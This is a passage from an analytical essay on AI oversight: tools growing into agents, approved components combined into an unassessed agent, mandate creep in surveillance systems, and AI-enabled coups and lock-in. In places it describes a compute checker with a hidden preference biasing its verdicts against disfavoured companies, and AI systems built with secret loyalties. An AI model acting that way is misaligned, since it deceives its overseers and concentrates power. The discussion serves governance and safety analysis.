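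| MAI-Thinking-1 (June) | General reasoning, strongest in mathematics and software | Reasons through problems and writes code |
| Scout (June) | Office tasks such as scheduling and preparing meetings | Runs in the background all the time |
| Healthcare model with the Mayo Clinic (June) | The "broadest scope" of clinical reasoning | To be used first inside the clinic |
| MAI Code 2 (November) | Software | Does engineering work for agents |
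| MAI Cyber 2 Flash (November) | Cybersecurity | Defends whole codebases as an agent |

Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) presents the model as a step towards humanist superintelligence, although it is a general model. The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) describes Scout as "always-on" and reports on a service that lets companies adapt Microsoft's models to their own work. Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026) reports that the team is building its own frontier models and tuning them for particular industries. The healthcare model most closely matches the promise. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* predicts that this model will reach a level that general-purpose systems can't match.

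Microsoft has therefore partly kept its promise about domains. It sells separate models for speech, images, code and security, and plans one for medicine. But in its November announcement, the company offers models cheap enough to "run agents 24-7", which is hard to reconcile with real restrictions on autonomy. In September it opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for its models, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), so it was still settling its rules ten months after the promise.

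Limiting a system's subject matter does not limit how long it runs without supervision. A cybersecurity agent that works around the clock can cover fewer subjects than a chatbot and still do far more damage.

### Does a given tool change?

This evidence supports the first two claims fairly well. Agents are more useful wherever waiting for a person is a serious drawback, and companies build and sell them. Announcements like Microsoft's are better evidence of what companies offer than of how customers use it, but companies are unlikely to keep releasing agents that nobody wants.

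The claim that a particular tool will itself become an agent needs evidence about the same product over time. GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft product for programmers, began by suggesting the next few lines of code. Delegation Risk Framework's *The Strong Tools Hypothesis* describes coding assistants of that kind as fairly low in agency, because each suggestion is independent and the assistant can only write code, not take actions. By October 2026, Microsoft AI (2026) was advertising an "agentic" model built into Copilot. YouTube's recommendations changed in a similar way. Branwen reports that YouTube moved from predicting which video a user would watch next to using reinforcement learning on the results of its recommendations.

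Other tools have kept to their original task. Compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a computer, have become much better at it without taking on other work, and databases still store and retrieve what users specify. A compiler has an exact specification, and its users would see it as a fault if it did more than they asked. Copilot's users, by contrast, saved time whenever it did one more step by itself. Its owner could add that step in an ordinary update, and the underlying models already had abilities that the product was not using.

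Neither Branwen nor Drexler counts how many tools were widened and how many stayed narrow, and such a count would be difficult because people notice the tools that change. The evidence supports the claim that operators tend to widen a tool if its users gain from each extra step and nobody else has to approve the change. The compute checker would resemble a compiler in its exact output and its need for outside approval, but if it were built on a general model, then like Copilot it would have many unused abilities that an update could switch on.

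*The Strong Tools Hypothesis* suggests measuring agency alongside ability whenever a new version arrives, as a precaution. A rise in agency without a rise in ability should be investigated, and if both rise, someone should ask whether the task required the added agency. The paper's own scores, such as 0.25 for a coding assistant and 0.6 for an autonomous coding agent, are rough judgements, and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure agency. A checker would need only simpler records, such as a list of the system's tools, the number of steps it takes without a person, and the data it keeps.

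### Joining approved parts

Tools can also be combined into an agent without any change to the tools themselves. *The Strong Tools Hypothesis* proposes building capable systems from components that are each low in agency, then discusses whether the combination could still be high in agency. Tallinn's outer loop, which queries a tool for the next step and carries it out, shows that it could. AutoGPT, an early program of this kind, gave a text predictor lasting goals and a way to work towards them without changing the predictor.

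Suppose an inspectorate runs four programs, each of which passed its own assessment.

| Program | What the assessors approved | What it adds to the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Record fetcher | Requests records from any data centre named to it | A way to investigate |
| Compute checker | Gives one of three answers about the records | A judgement about what to do next |
| Case log | Stores every answer | A memory |
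| Power controller | Cuts a data centre's power when it receives a valid signal | A way to act |

An engineer who is tired of copying results by hand writes a short script. It sends each of the checker's answers to the log, has the fetcher request more records from the same company after every "over limit", and signals the power controller after three such answers. The checker is still stateless and still gives one of three answers, but the combined system now looks for suspects, keeps a record of them and punishes them. That makes it an agent, and close to a small overseer, though no assessor has examined it.

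The limits on the parts do not carry over to the whole system. Statelessness no longer limits it, because the log gives it a memory. The short list of allowed answers also protects less, because each answer now steers a search. If the script used each answer to choose which of three groups of data centres to examine next, nine answers could single out any one of 10,000 centres, since 3⁹ is 19,683. A checker with a hidden preference could lead the system to a company that the checker disfavoured.

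Approving programs one at a time also leaves most of the possibilities unexamined. Four programs have 12 possible one-way connections between them, and ten have 90:

```
possible one-way connections = n × (n − 1)
```

The checker's draft mandate would forbid this script, because it requires a fixed schedule for the records and lets only member states impose penalties. But other organisations can also make these connections. The review panel might buy an assistant that turns the checker's answers into draft findings. A member state might install software that suspends chip deliveries to any company that the panel finds in violation. Both tools are sensible, and a person still signs each finding. But if the panel's members begin to sign drafts without reading them, an "over limit" answer from the checker will stop a company's chip deliveries without anyone having judged the case.

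The countries could treat every new connection as a change to the checker, even if the checker's code stays the same, and require an assessment of the joined system. The rule would be easier to enforce if the checker's answers went only to named people rather than to a feed that other programs can read. Members could also extend their test of the review panel, which uses planted false answers, to the whole chain, as long as they disconnected the final penalty first.

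## How mandates widen and power gathers at the centre

A system can be put to new uses without gaining new abilities. If a trade ministry began using the compute checker's answers to decide which companies to subsidise, nobody would have to change the model, its records or the three answers it can give. This is mandate creep, the gradual widening of what a system is authorised or used to do. Writers on surveillance call it function creep.

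### Creep or innovation

*The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system is properly there to do. A change is transformative if it turns the system into a different kind of thing, and imperceptible if it looks like more of the same at the time. Hundreds of publications a year use the term to criticise new technology, but according to Koops, nobody had previously written a paper about the concept itself.

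If the inspectorate adds 2,000 new data centres to the checker's list, the checker does more of its old job. If the inspectorate passes the checker's answers to the trade ministry, the checker may process no more records than before, but it is now being used for industrial policy.

The ministry would probably call its new use an innovation. For Koops, a change is creep rather than innovation when people have not sufficiently acknowledged it as a transformation that needs discussion. Someone who calls a change "creep" therefore claims that the system has changed in kind and that the necessary debate never took place. Others can dispute both claims, and both could be true even if the new use is a good one.

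Arif Kornweitz argues in *Change as a trace of dominant norms* that developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so creep is how these systems operate rather than an exception. A company that installs software to control who enters a building can use it to record attendance, and later to detect who is wearing a face mask. In Kornweitz's view, the belief that good design can control a system's use allows creep to happen.

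He adds that suspicion of a new use can do harm even if the new use never happens. The World Food Programme, the UN's food-aid agency, keeps a biometric database of people who receive aid. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to American agencies and retaliate. The Programme said that Palantir had no access to the personal data. The compute checker could face similar trouble if a government suspected the inspectorate of sharing records with a rival's spies.

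Some unplanned uses are beneficial. Kornweitz describes how Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that scored patients' health risks. They found that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients, because it measured need by past spending on each patient. Nobody had designed the program for research on racial bias. The compute checker's draft mandate forbids every other use of the records, so it would also stop outside researchers from finding out whether the checker treats small companies unfairly. Its drafters would need to add an exception for audits.

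Kornweitz's claim covers "any algorithmic system", which is broader than his examples can support. Compilers, by contrast, have kept to one task for decades. His account fits best where the data have many possible uses and the organisation holding them has many aims.

### Why a second use is hard to refuse

The simplest cause of mandate creep is that adding a use to an existing system can cost much less than building a new one. Suppose an inspection system cost $100 million to build, and a second use would cost $1 million and produce benefits worth $5 million. Nobody would have built the system for the second use alone, but once it exists, refusing that use means giving up $4 million. Data tools are easily repurposed in this way. Carrigan (2015), in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, quotes the media scholar Mark Andrejevic, who argues that repurposing is "all but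 irresistible" because the statistical tools that find customers likely to change phone company also serve to track terrorists.

Pooling data gives it more possible uses. The compute checker's records show how much a data centre calculated. Combined with customs records of chip imports and each company's job advertisements, they might show which company is about to release a new product. Each contributor agreed only to supply its own data, and perhaps none would have agreed to the combined use.

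Emergencies weaken resistance to new uses. States around the world extended surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the foreword to *Privatsphäre* (2023), a collection she edited, Marlene Straub writes that the structures behind it largely survived the outrage over Edward Snowden's revelations. In the same book, Maria Tzanou traces how the EU's Court of Justice first resisted such surveillance and then partly gave way. In 2014 the court struck down an EU law requiring bulk retention of data about people's communications. In 2020 it accepted general retention where a state faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". Tzanou thinks the later approach may be less naive because it comes with conditions and safeguards. But "foreseeable" is a broad word, and a compute treaty with a similar emergency clause would need to specify who decides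 that an emergency is over.

Dependence on the operator works more slowly. Suppose that after ten years the member states have dismissed their own inspectors, and only the inspectorate's engineers understand the checker. A government that dislikes a new use of the checker must then accept it or lose its inspections. The draft mandate lets any three members suspend the checker, but they can't credibly threaten to do so if nobody else can carry out the inspections.

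Editing a list is a quiet way to widen a mandate. American police use cameras that read the number plates of passing cars. Maass (2026) explains in *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* that the system instantly compares each plate with a "hotlist" of vehicles police are looking for. The camera works the same way whether the list contains stolen cars or the cars of people who attended a protest. In the experiment with dual-purpose image scanners, adding one picture to the list was enough to give a scanner a second task. For the compute checker, the equivalents of the list are the cap and the permitted data fields, which is why the draft mandate protects its annexes as strongly as its main text.

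### Apple's scanner and the EU's scanning law

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs against a list of known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its storage service. An Apple employee would look at an account only after about 30 matches. To make the list harder to misuse, Apple planned to include only images supplied by at least two child-protection organisations in different countries.

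Critics pointed out that Apple's method for detecting known child abuse images could match any other kind of image. Whoever controlled the list of images could add political cartoons, and a government might order Apple to do so. Apple promised to refuse such orders, but it postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. The following year Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, made the critics' argument in a letter to a campaign group, writing that scanning for one type of content would open the door to bulk surveillance. Apple never ran the scanner, so nobody knows whether the list would have expanded to other subjects.

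The EU has spent more than four years on a similar question.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | The European Commission proposes a law that would include scanning of encrypted messages |
| November 2023 | The European Parliament rejects that part |
| November 2025 | Member governments drop it too, but want to keep voluntary scanning |
| March 2026 | Parliament refuses to prolong the temporary rules that permit voluntary scanning |
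| April 2026 | The temporary rules lapse |
| July 2026 | The EU reinstates them until April 2028, except for end-to-end encrypted messages |

The temporary rules allow companies to search messages for abuse material voluntarily. According to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026), Parliament voted 311 to 228 against an extension. The expiry date therefore worked as intended and the rules lapsed, but the gap lasted less than four months. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU fills legal gap on child-abuse material* (2026) reports that the new rules run until 3 April 2028. In *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, Tomas Rudl (2026) describes the political manoeuvre that Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, used to get them through, and reports that the talks on a permanent law are meant to make this temporary exception lasting.

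Companies can also face pressure to scan when scanning is voluntary. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a critic who argued that the governments' 2025 plan would reward companies that scanned or penalise those that did not, making scanning a business expectation.

Negotiators hoped to finish the permanent law on 8 December 2026, but on 2 December they still disagreed on important points. According to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), at least nine governments want companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming (an adult approaching a child online to abuse them), while Parliament wants searches only for known images, among specific users and with prior approval. Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026) describes a leaked document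 in which Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, proposes to drop the explicit protection of encrypted messages. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow companies to check messages on the phone before encryption, which is close to what Apple had given up.

Supporters of the law have a serious case. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works against online abuse, warned that children's safety is at risk without a quick agreement (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). According to the leaked account of the talks, Spain's representative said that civil society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok.

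The proposed extensions differ in how much they change the scanner's job. Making the rules permanent would not change it. Detecting new images would require software that judges what a picture shows instead of comparing it with a list. Detecting grooming would require software that interprets conversations, which would make the scanner much more like a general overseer than like the compute checker.

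### Licence-plate readers and immigration enforcement

Flock Safety, the best-known American seller of licence-plate cameras, lets a police department share its camera data with departments across the country (Stanley, 2025, *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*). In May 2025 the public learned that local officers were running national searches on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that deports people. Stanley thinks nobody should have been surprised, since the American Civil Liberties Union had described in 2019 how ICE used a similar system from Motorola.

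By November 2026 Flock's network had well over 100,000 cameras. Wilkins (2026) reports in *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants* that ICE agents had obtained thousands of searches by asking state and local police to run them. A Flock spokesperson said it was the only major company in the field without a contract with the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department. ICE did not need a contract, because every search came from a police account that was entitled to search.

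Officers have to enter a reason for each search, and Flock has safeguards meant to restrict searches that use terms such as "immigration". Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told *The Atlantic* that officers had entered "investigation", "hehehe" and "LOL" as reasons. Requiring a reason does not restrain officers if the system accepts any entry and nobody follows up on the absurd ones.

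People can disagree about whether these searches count as creep, in the way Koops describes. Enforcing immigration law is a lawful federal task. Giaritelli (2026) reports in *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* that police in more than 2,300 departments assist ICE. Those departments may see the searches as part of their work, but residents who supported the cameras as a way to find stolen cars may disagree. In October 2026, about three dozen politicians wrote to ICE's acting director to object to what they called the "quiet expansion of a federal surveillance system".

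When agencies share data, it is only as protected as the most permissive agency's rules make it. A town can forbid its own officers to help ICE, but if it shares its camera data nationally, an officer elsewhere can search that data for ICE. The compute checker would face the same problem if every member state could query its records. Under the draft mandate nobody can, because the inspectorate supplies fixed fields on a fixed schedule.

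### Aadhaar and the limits of 2018

India began its Aadhaar programme in 2009 to give every resident a 12-digit number linked to fingerprints and iris scans. It was mainly meant to give people without papers an identity and to reduce fraud in welfare payments. Parliament did not pass a law to govern the programme until 2016, when about a billion people had already enrolled. In 2017 the government ordered people to link their numbers to their bank accounts, mobile phones and tax records.

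On 26 September 2018, the Supreme Court upheld the Aadhaar law by four votes to one and allowed the government to require Aadhaar for welfare benefits and tax returns. It struck down the compulsory links to bank accounts and phones, as well as a provision that let private companies demand the number under a contract. The judges also cut how long the authority could keep records of each identity check, from five years to six months.

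The ruling stopped some uses that were already under way, which is more than a warning or a code of conduct usually achieves. But the court ruled late, when closing the system would have caused great disruption because so many people were enrolled and welfare payments ran through it.

Some of the limits also proved temporary. In 2019 Parliament amended the law so that banks and phone companies could use Aadhaar with the customer's consent, and in 2025 the government changed the rules to let more private companies apply to use it. Consent makes a legal difference, but perhaps little practical difference to a customer if every other form of identification takes an hour.

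### Where widening stalled

In *Reassembling surveillance creep*, Bøge and Lauritsen (2017) describe one attempt to widen Denmark's police DNA database that succeeded and another that stalled. They argue that surveillance creep is never automatic, because somebody has to align laws, technology and people, which can be hard.

Denmark set up its DNA database in 2000 for serious crimes such as homicide, sexual assault and arson, so the police could not register people charged with burglary. That autumn, officers on the island of Bornholm noticed that the law allowed them to store unidentified DNA from any crime scene. A new laboratory technique could extract DNA from cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles, which burglars often left behind. In early 2001 a suspect's DNA matched four stored traces, and prosecutors eventually charged him with 44 counts of burglary and theft.

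Other districts copied the method. By 2004 more than half the profiles in the database were unidentified ones from burglaries. In 2005 the Danish parliament largely ratified what the police were already doing by changing the law so that they could register burglars and most other people charged with crimes that carry a prison sentence.

A plan to link police DNA databases across the EU stalled. Police in one country would send a DNA profile to the other countries' databases and receive an automatic "hit" or "no hit" within 15 minutes. The network was due in August 2011, but some countries had no database, and some governments struggled to find a majority for the necessary laws. Laboratories in different countries recorded different parts of the DNA, which raised the risk of false matches. Many databases ran on home-made software that was incompatible with the rest. Five years after the deadline,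 the network only partly worked, and Denmark had still not fully connected.

Engineers and legislators removed these obstacles one by one, and in 2024 the EU adopted a regulation that extends the exchange of police data to facial images. None of the obstacles was a safeguard, because incompatible software can delay a new use for years without requiring anyone to decide whether that use is a good idea.

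The network that detects nuclear tests is a better example of a mandate that held. Under a 1996 treaty, an organisation in Vienna runs more than 300 stations that pick up tremors, underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air and radioactive particles. It sends the data to all member states, which judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, members agreed to share data with tsunami warning centres. In 2011 the stations tracked radioactive material from the damaged Fukushima power plant.

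This mandate has widened too, but by open decisions and towards uses that threatened no member. The organisation has gained no power to punish a country. One reason may be that all members receive the same data, so none gains a private advantage from a new use. Another may be that seismometers can't monitor private communications. The case is less encouraging than it looks, though, because the treaty has never entered into force. The United States and China, among others, have not ratified it, and a body with so little authority is easier to keep within bounds than one that could shut down a data centre.

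These cases are good evidence of how mandates widen but poor evidence of how often they do, because they are all famous, and famous cases are a biased sample. Suppose 1,000 systems exist and the mandates of 50 of them widen. If scholars write about 40 of those 50 and only two of the other 950, about 95% of the published cases will involve widening, although only 5% of the mandates widened. Nobody knows the real numbers. Straub's foreword reports a finding that researchers cannot even roughly quantify how much the overall burden of surveillance in Europe has changed since 2001.

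### Testing or licensing

In 2026 a dispute of this kind arose over AI itself. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release, and explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

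*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. A company that has just watched a competitor lose its best models for almost three weeks is unlikely to treat the next government request as optional.

Some facts support the government's position. Export controls are a separate legal power that existed long before the framework, and the government used them to withdraw models that were already available. A true licensing system would require every developer to get permission before any release, and OpenAI complied with a request, not an order.

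The framework is voluntary if a company could refuse to take part and still release its model without any consequence, but it is in effect a licence if officials would respond to a refusal with export controls. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true, because in early November the administration was not releasing information about how the framework works (The Information, 2026, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Publishing the criteria and the government's requests would let people see when testing had become a condition of release, without weakening the framework.

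### From a wide mandate to central control

Neither Flock's cameras nor Aadhaar gave anyone control of a state. The argument that a general overseer might give someone that control needs further steps, and the best-known account of them is *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025). *AI-Enabled Coups* starts from the fact that people who seize power have always needed help from many others. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep working, so the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup in Moscow collapsed within days.

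AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle. Davidson and his co-authors identify three dangers. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone. A few people could also have access to abilities, such as hacking or weapons design, that nobody else can match.

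A simple calculation illustrates why the number of people matters. Suppose each person who receives an illegal order obeys it with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. If the order needs everyone's cooperation:

```
chance that everyone obeys = 0.9^n

n = 2:      81%
n = 20:     12%
n = 100:    0.003%
```

Real refusals are not independent, since soldiers watch what their comrades do, and a coup doesn't need everyone's cooperation. But a plan that needs more people is still more likely to meet refusals. By the earlier estimate, Bostrom's surveillance tags would need about 170,000 officers to review alarms. Those officers would be expensive, so a government would be tempted to have software do the reviews instead. That would remove 170,000 people who might object if the list of suspects consisted of opposition politicians.

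A general overseer would combine all three dangers. It would already watch everyone, have the means to intervene, and be tasked with preventing anyone else from building an equally strong system. Whoever could change its instructions would gain these powers. Widening mandates increase the danger because such a system can emerge without anyone openly proposing it. For example, a testing scheme can acquire the power to block projects, and a database of dangerous projects can grow to include ones that are merely inconvenient.

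The arrangement might also be permanent. Dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, when the army changed sides or when another country defeated them. An AI workforce does not grow old and might never change sides, and a world government has no foreign enemies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that advanced AI could preserve an institution's goals with almost perfect accuracy, by keeping many copies and correcting any errors. They think such an institution could pursue the same aims for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers backed it.

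That claim is about what is technically possible, and it assumes that the institution's builders succeed in fixing its goals. The earlier steps rest on firmer evidence. Governments extend surveillance and often keep it, and Straub's collection includes examples of illiberal European governments that have abused such powers. Nobody has yet observed a state in which AI replaced the people who might refuse orders, so from that step on the argument depends on how capable and obedient AI becomes.

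The compute checker can give only three answers, so it could not run a police state, but it could still help to concentrate power. If it returned "within limit" for one favoured developer and "over limit" for that developer's rivals, the favoured company would soon have the only advanced models. Davidson and his co-authors worry about this kind of exclusive access, which could arise here without anyone widening the checker's mandate.

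### Shared control, rivals and the danger of no oversight

One response is to divide control among several parties. Suppose there are three key holders, and each independently has a 10% chance of approving an improper order and a 10% chance of refusing a proper one.

| Approval needed from | Improper order goes through | Proper order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One key holder | 10% | 10% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
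| All three | 0.1% | 27% |

Requiring two approvals out of three reduces both kinds of error. Requiring all three protects much better against abuse, but more than a quarter of proper orders fail. Which rule is better depends on what the system can do. A delay in opening an inspection does little harm, so the countries could require unanimity there, but an overseer that has to stop a pandemic within hours could not wait for a reluctant third party. The case for removing the people who make the system safe gets stronger as the system becomes faster and more powerful.

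The figures also assume that the key holders decide independently. If one government appoints all three, or if they all consult the same AI adviser before voting, three approvals may protect no better than one. Davidson and his co-authors recommend sharing access to powerful AI among several institutions and auditing models for secret loyalties, which would address the problem of a shared adviser. The auditing results described earlier suggest that audits would still miss many hidden loyalties.

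A second reply is to have rival overseers. If the United States and China each ran one, neither could quietly take over the world, because the other would be watching, much as states inspect each other under most bilateral arms-control treaties. This arrangement would protect the two governments much better than their citizens, who would each live under a single overseer. The balance also might not last. If AI progress is fast enough, a lead of a few months could let one side disable the other's system. Knowing this, each side would have a reason to strike first.

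The countries could instead build no overseer because they consider any overseer too dangerous, but weak oversight can also let one actor dominate. A company or an intelligence agency that nobody inspects could secretly train a far more capable model and gain the same exclusive abilities that people fear an overseer's operator would have. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want more outside scrutiny of AI developers as well as limits on what governments may do with AI.

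A bounded system is attractive here because it can reveal a secret lead without creating a new centre of command. If the compute checker reports a giant unregistered training run at a registered data centre, every member state learns of it, and none gains the power to act alone. The checker would miss a run at an unregistered data centre, so members worried about such runs would have a legitimate reason to ask for a system that could search for them.
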